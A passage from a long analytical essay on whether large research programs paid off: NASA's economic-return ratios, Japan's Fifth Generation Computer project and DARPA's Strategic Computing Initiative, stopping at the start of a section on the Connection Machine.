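The 23 comes from a later stage, when Evans put the extra research into Chase's computer model of the whole economy. The model forecast that if NASA spent $1 billion more each year from 1975, GNP in 1984 would be $23.3 billion higher. It also forecast 800,000 more jobs and consumer prices 2% lower. The $23.3 billion is one year's gain after ten years of spending, and Evans did not present it as a return per dollar. The extra output over all ten years came to about $83.6 billion. Dividing that by the $10 billion spent gives the 8.3 to 1 that Hertzfeld reports, allowing for rounding.

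| Ratio | Benefit counted | Spending counted |
|---|---|---|
| 8.4 to 1 | Extra output in all ten years, from the full model ($83.6 billion) | Ten years ($10 billion) |
| 14 to 1 | Ten years of productivity gains from a single year's spending ($14 billion) | One year ($1 billion) |
| 23 to 1 | Extra output in 1984 alone, from the full model ($23.3 billion) | One year out of ten ($1 billion) |
| 62 to 1 | Productivity gains for ever from a single year's spending, discounted at 5% | One year ($1 billion) |

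Nobody seems to have used the last ratio, but it follows from Evans's assumptions as directly as the ratio of 14 does. The end date of the count affects the result more than any of the sixty equations. A ratio quoted from this study therefore means little without the period it covers.

Evans attributed the increase from $14 billion to $23.3 billion to multiplier effects, as cheaper goods led consumers to buy more and firms to hire. The larger economy seems to explain more of the increase, because the return is the same share of GNP in both cases. The $14 billion is 2.1% of average GNP from 1960 to 1974, and the $23.3 billion is 2.1% of the $1,091 billion GNP that Chase forecast for 1984.

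The forecast also assumed that the government would borrow the extra money rather than raise taxes or cut other programs, at a time when Chase expected high unemployment. In a separate exercise, Evans moved $1 billion to NASA from other civilian programs. Within the same year, manufacturing gained 20,000 jobs, mostly in aircraft and missiles, but real GNP did not change. Almost the whole case for NASA's special value therefore depended on the productivity equation.

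### The auditors, the rerun and the 52 industries

Senator William Proxmire, a well-known critic of government waste, asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, to examine the study. GAO's *NASA Report May Overstate the Economic Benefits of Research and Development Spending* (1977) attributed $21 billion of the forecast $23 billion to better technology and productivity, and the rest to the ordinary stimulus of government spending. GAO considered the study useful as exploratory research but not convincing proof that the benefits were so large. According to Hertzfeld, GAO also found the equation very unstable.

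Hertzfeld's more basic objection is that NASA's R&D, at around 0.25% of GNP, was smaller than the margin of error in the GNP statistics, so its effect would be hard to find in them. The data also covered too short a time, since Chase had only fifteen years of figures. Across 87 inventions by NASA contractors, an average of 5.2 years passed between the first NASA money and the first commercial use, and a major product can take 20 years to spread through the economy. Communications satellites took about that long, even though large telephone companies were ready to buy them. Evans defended the shorter delays with a survey in which companies expected research to lead to large-scale production in about five years on average, but a product's effect on the economy is only beginning at that point.

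NASA asked Chase to repeat the work in 1980 with a longer run of data. Chase could not repeat it exactly because the government had since revised all the statistics. Some of the original variables also turned out not to measure what they were supposed to. Chase made small corrections and ran the test again. This time, the effect of NASA's R&D on productivity was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

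The true effect could still have been large, because an estimate this noisy is as consistent with a large return as with none. Hertzfeld concludes that measuring NASA's overall return in this way is "difficult at best, and probably impossible". But the 43% depended on the first equation, and better data from the same firm did not support that equation, so after 1980 there was no longer a good reason to quote the 43%, or the 14 and the 23 that came with it.

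NASA also asked the Bureau of Labor Statistics to look for the effect one industry at a time, in the hope that a benefit too small to see in the whole economy would show up in industries close to aerospace. The bureau estimated returns of 15% to 30% on private R&D and of zero to 5% on government R&D. For NASA it found a positive effect on productivity in 3 industries, no clear effect in 16 and a negative effect in 33.

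If NASA's research had no effect on any industry, chance would still produce about three positive results among 52 industries at the 90% confidence level the bureau used, so the three it found are no evidence of a benefit. The 33 negative results are far too many to be chance, but it is hard to believe that space research made most of American industry less productive. The bureau attributed the negative results to the period it studied, 1960 to 1975, which began at the peak of a business cycle and ended at the bottom of one. It also suspected that the NASA variable reflected government orders rather than new knowledge. Both explanations are reasonable, but they are equally reasons to doubt Chase's positive result, which came from almost the same fifteen years.

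### Starting from particular technologies

Mathematica avoided these problems by asking how much sooner four technologies had arrived because of NASA. Its "probable" estimates of the benefits from 1975 to 1984 were $5,080 million for integrated circuits, $1,054 million for insulation for very cold liquefied gases, $701 million for the NASTRAN computer program and $111 million for gas turbines in power stations. The total was about $7 billion in 1975 dollars.

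The quality of the evidence varies a lot between the four cases. NASA's role is clear for NASTRAN, a program that calculates how structures such as aircraft and bridges behave under stress, because the agency's Goddard center developed it and released it to the public in 1970. Mathematica estimated the savings from NASTRAN by telephoning a sample of users. For gas turbines, it compared the fuel costs of older and newer machines. NASA's influence is most doubtful for integrated circuits, which make up almost three-quarters of the $7 billion total. If the Air Force and commercial buyers would have driven the development of chips just as quickly without NASA, the total falls to less than $2 billion.

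Mathematica pointed out that $7 billion was more than twice NASA's yearly budget, but this comparison is flattering because the four technologies grew out of many years of work. The $7 billion is less than a quarter of the $29 billion that NASA spent from 1959 to 1969, even before adjusting for inflation. However, the estimate omits NASA's other technologies and the benefits that these four produced after 1984, and Mathematica warned readers not to infer the agency's total benefits from it. The study is good evidence that a few of NASA's byproducts were worth a great deal, but it doesn't show whether all of them together were worth the cost.

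In 1977 the consulting firm Mathtech compared benefits with costs for nine of the more successful inventions to pass through NASA's technology transfer program. The ratios were 3 to 1 for research on the movement of trains, 4 to 1 for the heart pacemaker and for a firefighter's breathing system, 6 to 1 for meal systems, 8 to 1 for a method of diagnosing burns and 10 to 1 for a device that stimulates human tissue. The highest ratios were 41 to 1 for a laser tool for cataracts, 68 to 1 for a nickel-zinc battery and 340 to 1 for a zinc-rich paint.

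These ratios are so high because Mathtech counted only the cost of transferring and further developing each invention, not the cost of the original research. The defense of this choice is Hertzfeld's "but for" rule, which holds that without the transfer program, the inventions would have stayed in government documents or reached the market later. Mathtech also tried to count only the part of each benefit it could credit to the program, and it reduced the figures for unfinished products to reflect their chances of success.

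The size of such a ratio depends mainly on the cost of the transfer. Suppose an invention brought $34 million in benefits, the research behind it cost $10 million, and its transfer cost $100,000. The return is 340 to 1 on the transfer alone, but only about 3.4 to 1 once the research is included. Nobody later checked whether Mathtech's forecasts came true, which matters most for the products that were not yet on sale.

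*NASA Technology Utilization Program* evaluated the costs and benefits of four of the transfer program's main activities. Instead of picking successes, it used what it described as the largest known random sample of transfer costs and benefits, from research in 1976 and 1977. A random sample includes failures, so an analyst can fairly apply its average to the rest of the program. The evaluation still covers only the transfer of technology, not the missions that produced it.

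The European Space Agency took a third approach and asked its contractors how they had benefited. Researchers at Louis Pasteur University in Strasbourg interviewed more than 80% of them and published the results in 1978. The companies reported benefits from 1960 to 1980 worth 2.7 times the value of their contracts, although the figures for the last four years were forecasts. About two-thirds of the benefits arose outside their space business, which made up only around 3% of their activity.

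The largest share of the benefit, 34.6%, came from the workforce, through greater know-how and the chance to keep skilled teams together. Commercial advantages, such as the reputation a firm earns by meeting strict standards for space equipment, made up about 26%. New technology accounted for 22.4% and better management for 16.9%. If the contractors were right, trained people were worth more to them than new technology. That fits Bainbridge's view that a list of products leaves out most of what a space program contributes.

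The 2.7 ratio measures gains to the contractors, not to Europe as a whole. When a contractor wins business because of its reputation in space, a competitor may lose the same business, and the survey did not subtract such losses. It also did not count gains to customers or to companies that copied the technology. The contractors also had an interest in the agency's good name. The Strasbourg team warned that the ratio was not a complete return on investment, but Hertzfeld notes that much of the later literature treated it as one.

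### From estimates to slogans

NASA began to use the studies almost at once. *Economic Impacts of Space Shuttle*, a chapter in the agency's book on the Shuttle, refers to "several recent studies" and says that high-technology programs such as the Shuttle do more for the economy than most other R&D. The Midwest study could not support that comparison because it had assumed that all R&D was equally productive. The Chase study supported it only through the 0.426 figure that disappeared in the rerun.

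People kept citing the ratios after the studies had lost credibility. Pike traced the figure of 7 to an article in *Astronomy* magazine in February 1991, twenty years after Midwest's report, and the figure of 23 to Chase. The *National Journal* still gave 14 to 1 as the top of the range in 2010. Each ratio came from a forecast with a time limit and a long list of assumptions, but was repeated as a plain statement of what a dollar returns. The figure of 23 was distorted the most, because the repeated version left out nine of the ten years of spending.

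Hertzfeld wrote in the 1980s that people often ask economists for a "bottom line" such as 10 to 1, and that the numbers they get are mostly misquoted and misused. He thought nobody should attempt such a figure for the whole space program, since economic return was never its main purpose. That goes too far if the figure is meant to test a claim that the program paid for itself, because that claim is about economic return. But his complaint about misuse has held up well. The blog NASA Watch reported in *NASA Cannot Answer a Simple Basic Question on Its Value* (2016) that the agency could not identify the research behind a talking point about its economic value that senior staff used repeatedly.

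## Japan's Fifth Generation Computer project, 1982 to 1995

Supporters of Japan's Fifth Generation Computer project have mostly defended it by pointing to programming languages, free software and trained researchers, few of which ever had a price. They have seldom cited ratios of economic return to spending like NASA's.

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) planned the project from 1979 to 1981. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) relays an account by Koichi Furukawa, a deputy director of the project's institute, that the planning committee held over a hundred meetings and considered workstations, scientific supercomputers and several other machines. The committee chose a computer that would draw conclusions from stored knowledge. Its prototype was to have a thousand processors and make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences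 per second, where an inference is roughly one application of a rule.

MITI presented the plan at an international conference in October 1981. In 1982 it founded the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) with private companies, which lent ICOT their engineers for a few years at a time. MITI spent about ¥8 billion in the first three years, ¥22 billion in the next four and ¥25 billion in the last four. The total, about ¥54 billion, was $417 million at Ishikawa's exchange rate. ICOT had between 40 and 100 researchers at any time, and in 1991 another 500 people worked on the project at contracted companies.

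People still disagree about whether MITI wanted a commercial success. According to *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), a history of the best-known logic programming language, the project was meant to boost Japan's computer industry. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, insist that competitiveness was never the goal and that MITI was paying for basic research to benefit the international community. Furukawa's account partly supports them, since the planners wanted to move from catching up with foreign technology to making scientific contributions. But MITI considered in its final review how soon companies could sell the results, so Nakamura and Shibuya probably overstate their case.

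### The bet on logic programming

In logic programming, the programmer writes facts and rules, and the computer answers questions by reasoning from them. For example, it can work out that Ann is Carl's grandparent from the facts that Ann is Beth's parent and Beth is Carl's parent, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. Prolog, the language ICOT started with, searches for an answer by trying one rule and, if that fails, going back to try another.

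ICOT had to connect reasoning software with parallel hardware, and in 1982 nobody knew how. The project's central "working hypothesis", as Ueda (2018) calls it in *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency*, was that one logic language could serve both. The language had to be powerful enough for writing an entire operating system, but Prolog had no good way for concurrent processes to communicate.

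Keith Clark and Steve Gregory at Imperial College London had already described a logic language for concurrent processes in 1981, and Ehud Shapiro of Israel's Weizmann Institute was developing another. ICOT invited all three to Tokyo in October 1983. Kazunori Ueda, a young ICOT researcher at the time, recalled Shapiro's verdict on the draft requirements in a 2018 talk, *Making Languages*: "Too many good features." The design group then looked for the smallest set of features that would be enough. In December 1984 Ueda proposed Guarded Horn Clauses (GHC) and wrote a working prototype in a day and a half. ICOT made GHC the basis of KL1, the language of its parallel machines.

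The following lines of GHC run two searches at once and report which one finishes first.

```
first(found, _, Winner) :- true | Winner = a.
first(_, found, Winner) :- true | Winner = b.
search_a(X) :- true | X = found.
search_b(Y) :- true | Y = found.
```

:- first(X, Y, Winner), search_a(X), search_b(Y).
```

The last line starts three processes that share the variables X and Y. Each variable starts empty and can receive a value only once. The process `first` can use its first rule only when X contains `found`, and its second only when Y does. It may not fill in either variable itself while checking the rules, so it waits until one search delivers a result. It then commits to the matching rule and permanently discards the other. If both results have arrived, it may pick either rule. The part just before the vertical bar is the guard, where a programmer can put further conditions, and `true`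 means there are none.

Prolog would fill in X itself, return `a`, and save the second rule to try if it later had to backtrack. GHC's waiting rule coordinates the processes without separate instructions, whether they run on one processor or hundreds.

In *Parallel Basic Software*, an ICOT report, Chikayama (1994) admits that giving up Prolog's automatic search made KL1 a lower-level language than Prolog and widened the gap between KL1 and the applications. Furukawa later conceded that most of ICOT's research on artificial intelligence never became part of the parallel system, with a theorem prover as the main exception. ICOT's approach therefore worked for the hardware and the operating system, but much less well for the reasoning software that was supposed to justify them.

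Carl Hewitt, who had proposed the rival Actor model in 1973, makes a different criticism in *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009). He thinks ICOT misjudged the importance of sending messages directly between processes. Processes in ICOT's language, GHC, could exchange messages through shared variables and even send one another new channels, so his objection applies to how conveniently the language passed messages, not to whether it could.

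### Why workstations overtook the inference machines

ICOT built its machines in stages. The speeds below come from Ueda's talk and are only roughly comparable, because the first two machines ran a form of Prolog and the others ran KL1.

| Machine | Date | Processors | Inferences per second | Copies built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI-I | December 1983 | 1 | 35,000 | 100 |
| PSI-II | December 1986 | 1 | 330,000 | 300 |
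| Multi-PSI | March 1988 | 64 | 5 million | 6 |
| PIM/m | 1992 | 256 | 200 million | Not given |

The PIM/m reached the lower part of the target range for speed. The largest model, the PIM/p, had 512 processors, about half the planned number. The theorem prover ran 220 times faster on 256 processors than on one. Such a speedup is hard to achieve when a search branches unpredictably, because the program must keep dividing the work among processors as it runs. In *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project*, Uchida (1994) thought this was probably the first time that major AI applications had sped up almost in proportion to the number of processors.

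ICOT's own software soon showed that the special hardware had little value. In November 1993, ICOT released KLIC, a compiler that translates KL1 into the common language C so that KL1 programs can run on ordinary computers. On a workstation with DEC's new Alpha processor, KLIC reached 3.7 million inferences per second. The PIM/m's processors averaged about 0.8 million each, so one standard processor could do the work of nearly five of them a year or so after ICOT finished that machine.

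ICOT also ran the non-parallel core of KLIC on a PIM/p. On average, it was about as fast as the version ICOT had designed for that machine, although it did not use the machine's special features. Chikayama explains that the comparison favored KLIC, partly because the original version was also ready for parallel work, which slowed it down, and used 64 bits per pointer where KLIC used 32. But a machine built for one language should have had a clear advantage in that language.

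Makers of standard processors could spread the cost of frequent redesigns over many customers, but ICOT built experimental machines in small numbers, and Chikayama writes that it was too early to consider their cost. KL1 was the only high-level language on these machines, so a buyer could not have run existing programs on them. MITI's reviewers rated the research highly as academic work but concluded that companies could not turn it into products within a few years. In 1993 Furukawa still forecast that inference machines would reach 1 billion inferences per second by about 2000. The follow-on project, which ran from 1993 to 1995 on a budget of ¥1.3 billion a year, instead moved the software to ordinary Unix machines.

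### Languages, a compiler and a theorem prover

Concurrent logic programming is the byproduct most closely associated with ICOT, but Clark and Gregory had the basic idea before the project began. ICOT contributed a simpler design, GHC, and showed that it worked in a very large system, including an operating system of about 200,000 lines. *Logic programming in the context of multiparadigm programming*, which includes a history of the research language Oz, credits GHC with simplifying the field considerably and lists it among Oz's ancestors. Without ICOT, the teams in London and Israel would have carried on, and somebody would probably have found a similar simplification within a few years, though with less money and a smaller audience.

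Ueda traces several later languages to this work. They include Constraint Handling Rules, which programmers use to build solvers; IBM's X10, for supercomputers; and Swift (unrelated to Apple's Swift), for running many scientific programs in parallel. Ian Foster of Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Ueda that Swift is "really CLP in another guise", meaning concurrent logic programming, but that two earlier descendants, PCN and CC++, are "long gone". Foster had been a colleague of Clark's in the London group, whose language Parlog came before GHC, so ICOT can claim only part of the credit for Swift. Research on concurrent logic languages continues, and *GLP* (Shapiro, 2026) presents a new one intended for AI. All of these are specialist languages, and mainstream programming did not adopt their approach.

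ICOT has a weaker claim to constraint programming. In this style, a programmer states conditions that the answer must satisfy, and the computer finds values that satisfy them. Ivan Sutherland's drawing program Sketchpad did this in 1963. ICOT designed two constraint languages, CIL for describing the meaning of sentences and CAL for solving nonlinear equations. CAL relied on an algorithm that Bruno Buchberger had published in 1965. ICOT used CIL in its language-understanding system, but few people elsewhere seem to have used either language. GHC mattered more to constraint programming. In the late 1980s Michael Maher and Vijay Saraswat gave concurrent logic programming a firmer theory by treating the messages between processes as constraints, and GHC was one of the existing languages they could draw on.

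ICOT gave its software away from August 1992, beginning with 77 programs. By late 1994, people at about 2,200 sites in 45 countries had downloaded 12,000 files, or five or six per site. Many of the first programs could not run without a PIM, so the early downloads are better evidence of curiosity than of use. The KLIC compiler was more practical. It ran about twice as fast as SICStus Prolog, a widely used system, partly because it did not have to keep track of alternatives to go back to. Uchida reports that dozens of universities taught parallel programming with it. Ueda's laboratory at Waseda University maintained KLIC until the early 2000s and revived it in 2016. Few users probably depended on it, since it went unmaintained for over a decade.

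The theorem prover, MGTP, has the most definite achievement: ICOT and researchers at the Australian National University used it to settle some open problems about quasigroups. A quasigroup of size n amounts to an n-by-n table in which each of n symbols appears exactly once in every row and column, like a sudoku without the boxes. Mathematicians wanted to know whether any tables of certain sizes also satisfy an extra equation. MGTP searched systematically for such a table, and if it ruled out every possibility, that proved none existed. ICOT later built the prover into an experimental system for legal reasoning.

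Automatic theorem provers had existed since the 1950s, and MGTP began as a version of SATCHMO, a tiny Prolog program from a European laboratory. Chikayama concedes that MGTP was weaker on some kinds of problem than provers that used other methods, including constraint-based systems. ICOT's parallel machines therefore produced some results in algebra earlier than they would otherwise have appeared, but probably not much earlier, and few people outside the field were waiting for them.

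### Trained researchers

If the machines had no buyers and the languages had few users, most of the project's benefit may have come through its researchers. Engineers came to ICOT from competing companies, worked with leading foreign scientists, and then returned to their companies. About 30 of the project's researchers moved to major universities between 1991 and 1993, according to Uchida, and many received doctorates for their work on it.

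Foreign researchers evaluating the project in June 1992 praised this training. Clark (1992), in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, wrote that ICOT had trained "a new generation of computer scientists and engineers" who could now compete internationally. In a report with the same title, Sten-Åke Tärnlund expected significant spinoffs once the engineers returned to their companies. Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, rated ICOT's research environment equal to those at IBM and SRI, but noted that most foreign researchers considered the lack of competitive hardware the project's main failure.

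Several of these evaluators had close ties to ICOT, which they mostly declared. Clark had helped persuade it to adopt a concurrent language, and wrote of having a "vested interest" in its success and of owing a professorship to the attention the project brought. Tick had worked there for a year. Bibel (1992), who had known the project's leaders since 1979 and spent two weeks at ICOT in 1990, judged the project "an outstanding success" in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*. Haridi and Sundström, of the Swedish Institute of Computer Science, praised ICOT's languages in *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*. Clark believed their institute would not have existed without the Japanese project.

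An expert without such ties would have been hard to find, since ICOT was at the center of a small field. The evaluators are a good source on how well young researchers presented their work, but less useful on the value of the training. In 1992 nobody knew what the engineers would go on to do, and comparing ICOT with other uses of ¥54 billion was not the evaluators' job.

The more detached studies are less independent than they look. In *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research* (*Research Policy*, 1997), Odagiri, Nakamura and Shibuya conclude that the project's most important effect was to help knowledge spread. They also find that a temporary institute with borrowed staff suited Japan, where researchers rarely changed employers. This is a good argument for additionality, because Japanese engineers usually could not learn a rival's methods by taking a job there, as American engineers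 could. The three nevertheless doubt that the project could be a model for others. Nakamura and Shibuya had already declared the project a success in their own 1995 study, which MITI's research institute published as a book.

The evidence from patents is weak. *Policy Effects of MITI's Computer Projects* (Nakamura, Watanabe and Ouchi, 2000) compared six companies that took part in three MITI computer projects, including this one, with 18 electronics companies that did not. The participants applied for more patents per yen of research spending. But they were leading computer makers and may have patented more before the projects began. The comparison could not detect this, because it treated a company as a participant in every year from 1982 to 1999. A second test found a significant link between the projects and sales at only three of the six companies, and the link faded over time. Neither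 test can separate the Fifth Generation project's effects from those of the other two.

Branstetter and Sakakibara used a better method in *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* They studied a large number of Japanese government-sponsored consortia and measured each company's patents in the relevant technology before, during and after it took part. Consortia worked best when they concentrated on basic research and when members had a lot to learn from one another, and slightly less well when members competed for the same customers. ICOT did basic research, but its members were direct competitors. These findings make it more believable that ICOT's companies learned something useful, but they don't show how much.

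A rough calculation suggests that training alone could not have justified the cost. With an average of 70 researchers staying three years each, about 250 people would have passed through ICOT in eleven years, at a cost of ¥216 million (about $1.7 million) per person. Including the 500 company staff of 1991 lowers this to ¥72 million (about $550,000). Either sum would have paid for several doctorates. The money was well spent only if the training was far better than ordinary graduate study or the project's other results were worth a good deal.

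### Ueda's case for the project

Ueda has made the fullest case against calling the project a failure. Ueda invented GHC and so is hardly neutral, but the argument is worth considering. Ueda argues that MITI's technical goal was to find out how to process knowledge on parallel computers, and that logic programming was a hypothesis about how to do it. On this view, the project succeeded because the researchers tested the hypothesis by building a language, an operating system and machines that worked together.

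Ueda also argues that the ideas were ahead of their time. GHC processes could create new communication channels and send them to one another more than five years before the pi-calculus, now a standard mathematical theory of concurrency, described the same ability. Few programmers needed these ideas in the 1980s, but now every phone and laptop has several processor cores. After reviving KLIC, Ueda found that a single modern core ran its programs ten times faster than ten cores had twenty years earlier. The ideas also led to Ueda's later languages, including LMNtal, which represents programs as networks of links and can check every state a system might reach. Ueda compares programming languages to a gene pool worth keeping varied, because nobody knows which ideas people will need later.

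Ueda thinks no single score makes sense for the project as a whole. A large program has academic, economic, social and human results, at home and abroad, and nobody can rerun history with the money spent differently. Ueda also thinks even 25 years is too soon to judge the academic value of the project's concepts.

Some of this is convincing. The organizer who invited Ueda to give the 2018 talk, born in 1981, had grown up believing that the project was a great failure, but no longer thought so after hearing an earlier lecture. The technical results were real, and "failure" is too simple a word for them. But if nobody can compare the project with the alternatives, its defenders cannot show that it was worth the money either. At a discount rate of 5%, a benefit that arrives in 2018 is worth only about 17% as much in 1982 as an immediate one, so late benefits have to be much larger to justify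 the same spending. The spread of multicore processors also helps ICOT's case only if people used its ideas to program them, and most did not.

### Rival programs abroad

The project's largest effect may have been to lead other governments to fund rival programs, such as Strategic Computing in the United States. Clark thought that ESPRIT, the European Community's information technology program, and Britain's Alvey Programme "almost certainly would not have started" without the Japanese project, or would have received much less money. Clark also credited it with three industry-backed research institutes: MCC in the United States, ECRC in Munich and the Swedish institute.

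Some of this is well supported. A British delegation of academics, officials and business people attended the 1981 conference in Japan, and Ray (1993), in a report for a Japanese government institute, treats Alvey as a case study of a European response. It is harder to say how much of ESPRIT would have happened anyway, and the answer matters a great deal because ESPRIT cost about $5.6 billion, some 13 times as much as the Fifth Generation project.

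Whether the extra spending was a benefit depends on what it produced. Suppose the Japanese announcement caused a tenth of the spending on ESPRIT, or $560 million. The world gained $112 million if the resulting research was worth $1.20 for every dollar spent, and lost the same amount if it was worth 80 cents. Supporters who list the rival programs as achievements are counting the spending itself as a gain, and they tend to be computer scientists, whose field received the money.

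Treleaven argues in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, another foreign evaluation, that the project's main effect abroad was to change how governments organized research. Before the project, according to Treleaven, European companies and universities had little contact even within one country. Closer contact could have been valuable even where the projects themselves disappointed, though Treleaven's claim rests on one observer's judgment.

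The gain to Japan is doubtful, since the project its taxpayers funded had prompted other countries to subsidize competitors of Japanese companies. Some of the benefit did return to Japan, because ICOT based its theorem prover on SATCHMO, a small program written by researchers at ECRC. Clark said ECRC was one of the institutes that would not have existed without ICOT.

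## DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, 1983 to 1993

The American response to Japan's project cost more than twice as much and fell further short of its goal. In October 1983 DARPA published a ten-year plan for machines that could see, understand speech and reason. The agency's official accounts, which Roland and Shiman (2002) obtained for *Strategic Computing*, add up to $1,000,417,775.68. This was in addition to DARPA's existing budget for computer research. DARPA had been funding similar work since 1962, often in the same laboratories, and continued to fund it after 1993. Lists of the program's achievements therefore tend to include work that the ordinary budget paid for.

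DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history and later withdrew its support. An official there feared that a favorable book would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use a critical one against it. Eric Gilliam, who writes histories of research programs for people who run them, takes a kinder view of the program in essays for the Good Science Project. He draws heavily on Roland and Shiman's research, so the two accounts differ mainly in their assessment of the same events.

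Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, pictured the program as a pyramid. Equipment and services for researchers formed the base. Above them came better chips, then parallel computers, then AI software to run on them. The software included expert systems, which apply rules collected from specialists, such as "if fuel pressure falls while the pump is running, check the valve". Kahn expected useful machines to follow once each layer had improved, and did not want to specify them in advance.

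Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, doubted that Congress would pay for such an open-ended plan, so he insisted on three military demonstrations with targets and dates. The published plan contained both Kahn's pyramid and Cooper's timelines, although Kahn wanted the applications to emerge from the research and Cooper wanted to choose the applications first and direct the research toward them.

### The three demonstrations

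| Demonstration | Promised in 1983 | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Land Vehicle, for the Army | Scout up to 50 km across country at up to 60 km/h, avoid obstacles and report back | 20 km/h on a test track and one extended cross-country drive; canceled in 1988 |
| Pilot's Associate, for the Air Force | Advise a pilot on tactics, navigation and faults as events unfold | Worked in a simulator at a sixth of the necessary speed in 1988; never entered service |
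| Battle management, for the Navy | Track forces, propose and compare plans, and explain them | In use at Pearl Harbor by 1987 |

Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, won a $10.6 million contract to build the land vehicle. In May 1985 the vehicle followed a road for about 1,000 meters in about 1,000 seconds, a slow walking pace. It later passed harder tests, but small changes in light and shadow could disrupt its vision software. One program for avoiding obstacles worked on the demonstration road but failed in a parking lot. Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, complained that the company was looking for existing techniques that would get it through the next demonstration.

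The Army had never asked for a robot scout. One officer objected that the vehicle would be an easy target because it was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA dropped the performance targets in late 1987, after spending more than $13 million on the first phase, and canceled the project in April 1988.

The Pilot's Associate had a more willing customer. DARPA gave Lockheed $13.2 million and McDonnell Aircraft $8.8 million, and both companies added their own money because they hoped to win the contract for the Air Force's next fighter. In March 1988 Lockheed's version dealt with a stuck fuel valve and planned a new mission in a simulator, but it needed 180 minutes to process 30 minutes of flight. Faster computers could have fixed the delay. It was harder to fix the conflicting advice that the system's several expert systems sometimes gave the pilot. The system also could not recognize certain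 maneuvers.

Battle management succeeded partly because it was easier. The system ran in a quiet room, did not need vision, and could spend minutes on a problem. The developers also installed their prototype near the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor and fed it the same data headquarters received, so that naval officers could test it and suggest changes. By 1987 it had cut some planning tasks from 15 hours to as little as 90 minutes.

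### Why the parts never joined

The demonstrations started at about the same time as the research that was supposed to make them possible. A contractor with a test in six months could not wait for a chip or a vision program that might arrive in four years, so it used what it could buy. Martin Marietta built its first vehicle largely from standard parts.

The most important missing part was a general-purpose expert system. DARPA hired two young companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to write software that would do the reasoning for any task once a user supplied the rules. Expert systems of the time had about 2,000 rules and could apply 50 to 100 of them a second. DARPA hoped for 30,000 rules, applied at 12,000 a second. IntelliCorp improved several features of its existing product but could not combine everything it had promised. Teknowledge delivered its system late, in a form the demonstrations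 could not use.

Jack Schwartz, who took over the computing office in 1987, told both companies not to expect further contracts. He had argued that expert systems succeeded through clever programming for narrow tasks rather than through any general principles of intelligence. The program's experience supports this view, since the expert systems that worked were those that programmers wrote for a particular job. Computer vision had a similar problem, because faster computers could process more of an image but nobody had a general method for working out what was in it.

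Poor management made things worse. DARPA had seven directors during the program, including one acting director, and Roland and Shiman identify at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme. Budget cuts followed in 1986 and 1987. But steadier management would probably not have produced machine intelligence, because no one knew how to build two of its main components. Roland and Shiman contrast the program with Apollo, whose managers had all the necessary technology in hand or within reach and mainly had to integrate it.

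By the late 1980s the managers had largely changed the goal. Stephen Squires, who ran the work on parallel computers, wanted a machine that could perform a trillion operations a second, which would be best suited to scientific calculations such as climate models. In 1991 DARPA put AI software and computer hardware into separate offices. Roland and Shiman write that only the accountants noticed when Strategic Computing ended on June 30, 1993.

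### From the land vehicle to driverless cars

DARPA had funded computer vision research since the mid-1970s, at $2 million to $3 million a year. Strategic Computing raised this to $8 million or $9 million. Ronald Ohlander, who managed the vision research, worried that Martin Marietta was too busy with demonstrations to try new ideas, and wanted to see what a university could do with much less money. Carnegie Mellon already had a small robot vehicle. From about 1986 it received $1.2 million for two larger ones, called NavLabs, which had room for computers and graduate students, who could fix the software during a drive.

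In 1988 one of those students, Dean Pomerleau, described a program called ALVINN that steered with a neural network. Other teams wrote rules for finding the edges of a road, but Pomerleau showed the network about 1,200 simulated road images, and it adjusted its internal connections until its steering matched the correct direction for each one. At first it drove about as well as the university's other software. By 1990, according to Chuck Thorpe, who managed the NavLab work, it was ready for the Pennsylvania Turnpike. In 1995, two years after Strategic Computing ended, a later program that used some of the same ideas steered a NavLab for 98% of a trip from Washington, D.C. to San Diego, while the two researchers on board worked the accelerator and brake.

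DARPA returned to driverless vehicles with a race across the Mojave Desert in March 2004. No vehicle finished the course of more than 140 miles, and Carnegie Mellon's went farthest, at about seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. Stanford University's won the $2 million prize, and Carnegie Mellon's two vehicles came second and third. Red Whittaker, who led the Carnegie Mellon team, had worked on the university's robot vehicles in the 1980s. Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanford's team, had been on the Carnegie Mellon faculty until 2003. Thrun started Google's driverless car project in 2009 and recruited Chris Urmson from Whittaker's team. The project became Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis.

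The program is therefore linked to Waymo mostly through people and institutions. Strategic Computing helped make Carnegie Mellon a center for robot driving, and the university trained or employed many of the people who later built driverless cars. The machines had changed a great deal by 2005, with satellite positioning and much better laser scanners and computers. DARPA paid for the races out of later budgets.

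Driverless cars would also have emerged without Strategic Computing. In Germany, Ernst Dickmanns and colleagues at the military university in Munich had a van driving itself along an empty autobahn at over 90 km/h by 1987, when the Martin Marietta vehicle was reaching 20 km/h. In 1995 their Mercedes drove itself most of the way from Munich to Denmark and back. Without the program, American researchers would probably have started later, but they could have learned from the Germans.

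As with integrated circuits, though, even a short delay could matter. Suppose driverless cars are worth $10 billion a year from 2025. At a discount rate of 5%, having them one month sooner is worth about $810 million in 2025, or about $120 million discounted to 1986. The extra money for vision, about $6 million a year, would have come to $60 million over ten years. Saving one month would therefore have repaid the vision research twice over, and saving about eight months would have repaid the whole program. Nobody knows how much time, if any, the program saved.

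### The Connection Machine

Most computers of the early 1980s had one main processor, which fetched data from memory and worked on it one step at a time. Daniel Hillis, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wanted to spread the work over tens of thousands of simple processors, each with its own small memory. They would all carry out the same instruction at once on different data. To smooth a picture, for example, each processor could hold one dot and average it with its neighbors. Hillis called the design the Connection Machine and hoped it would run AI programs.

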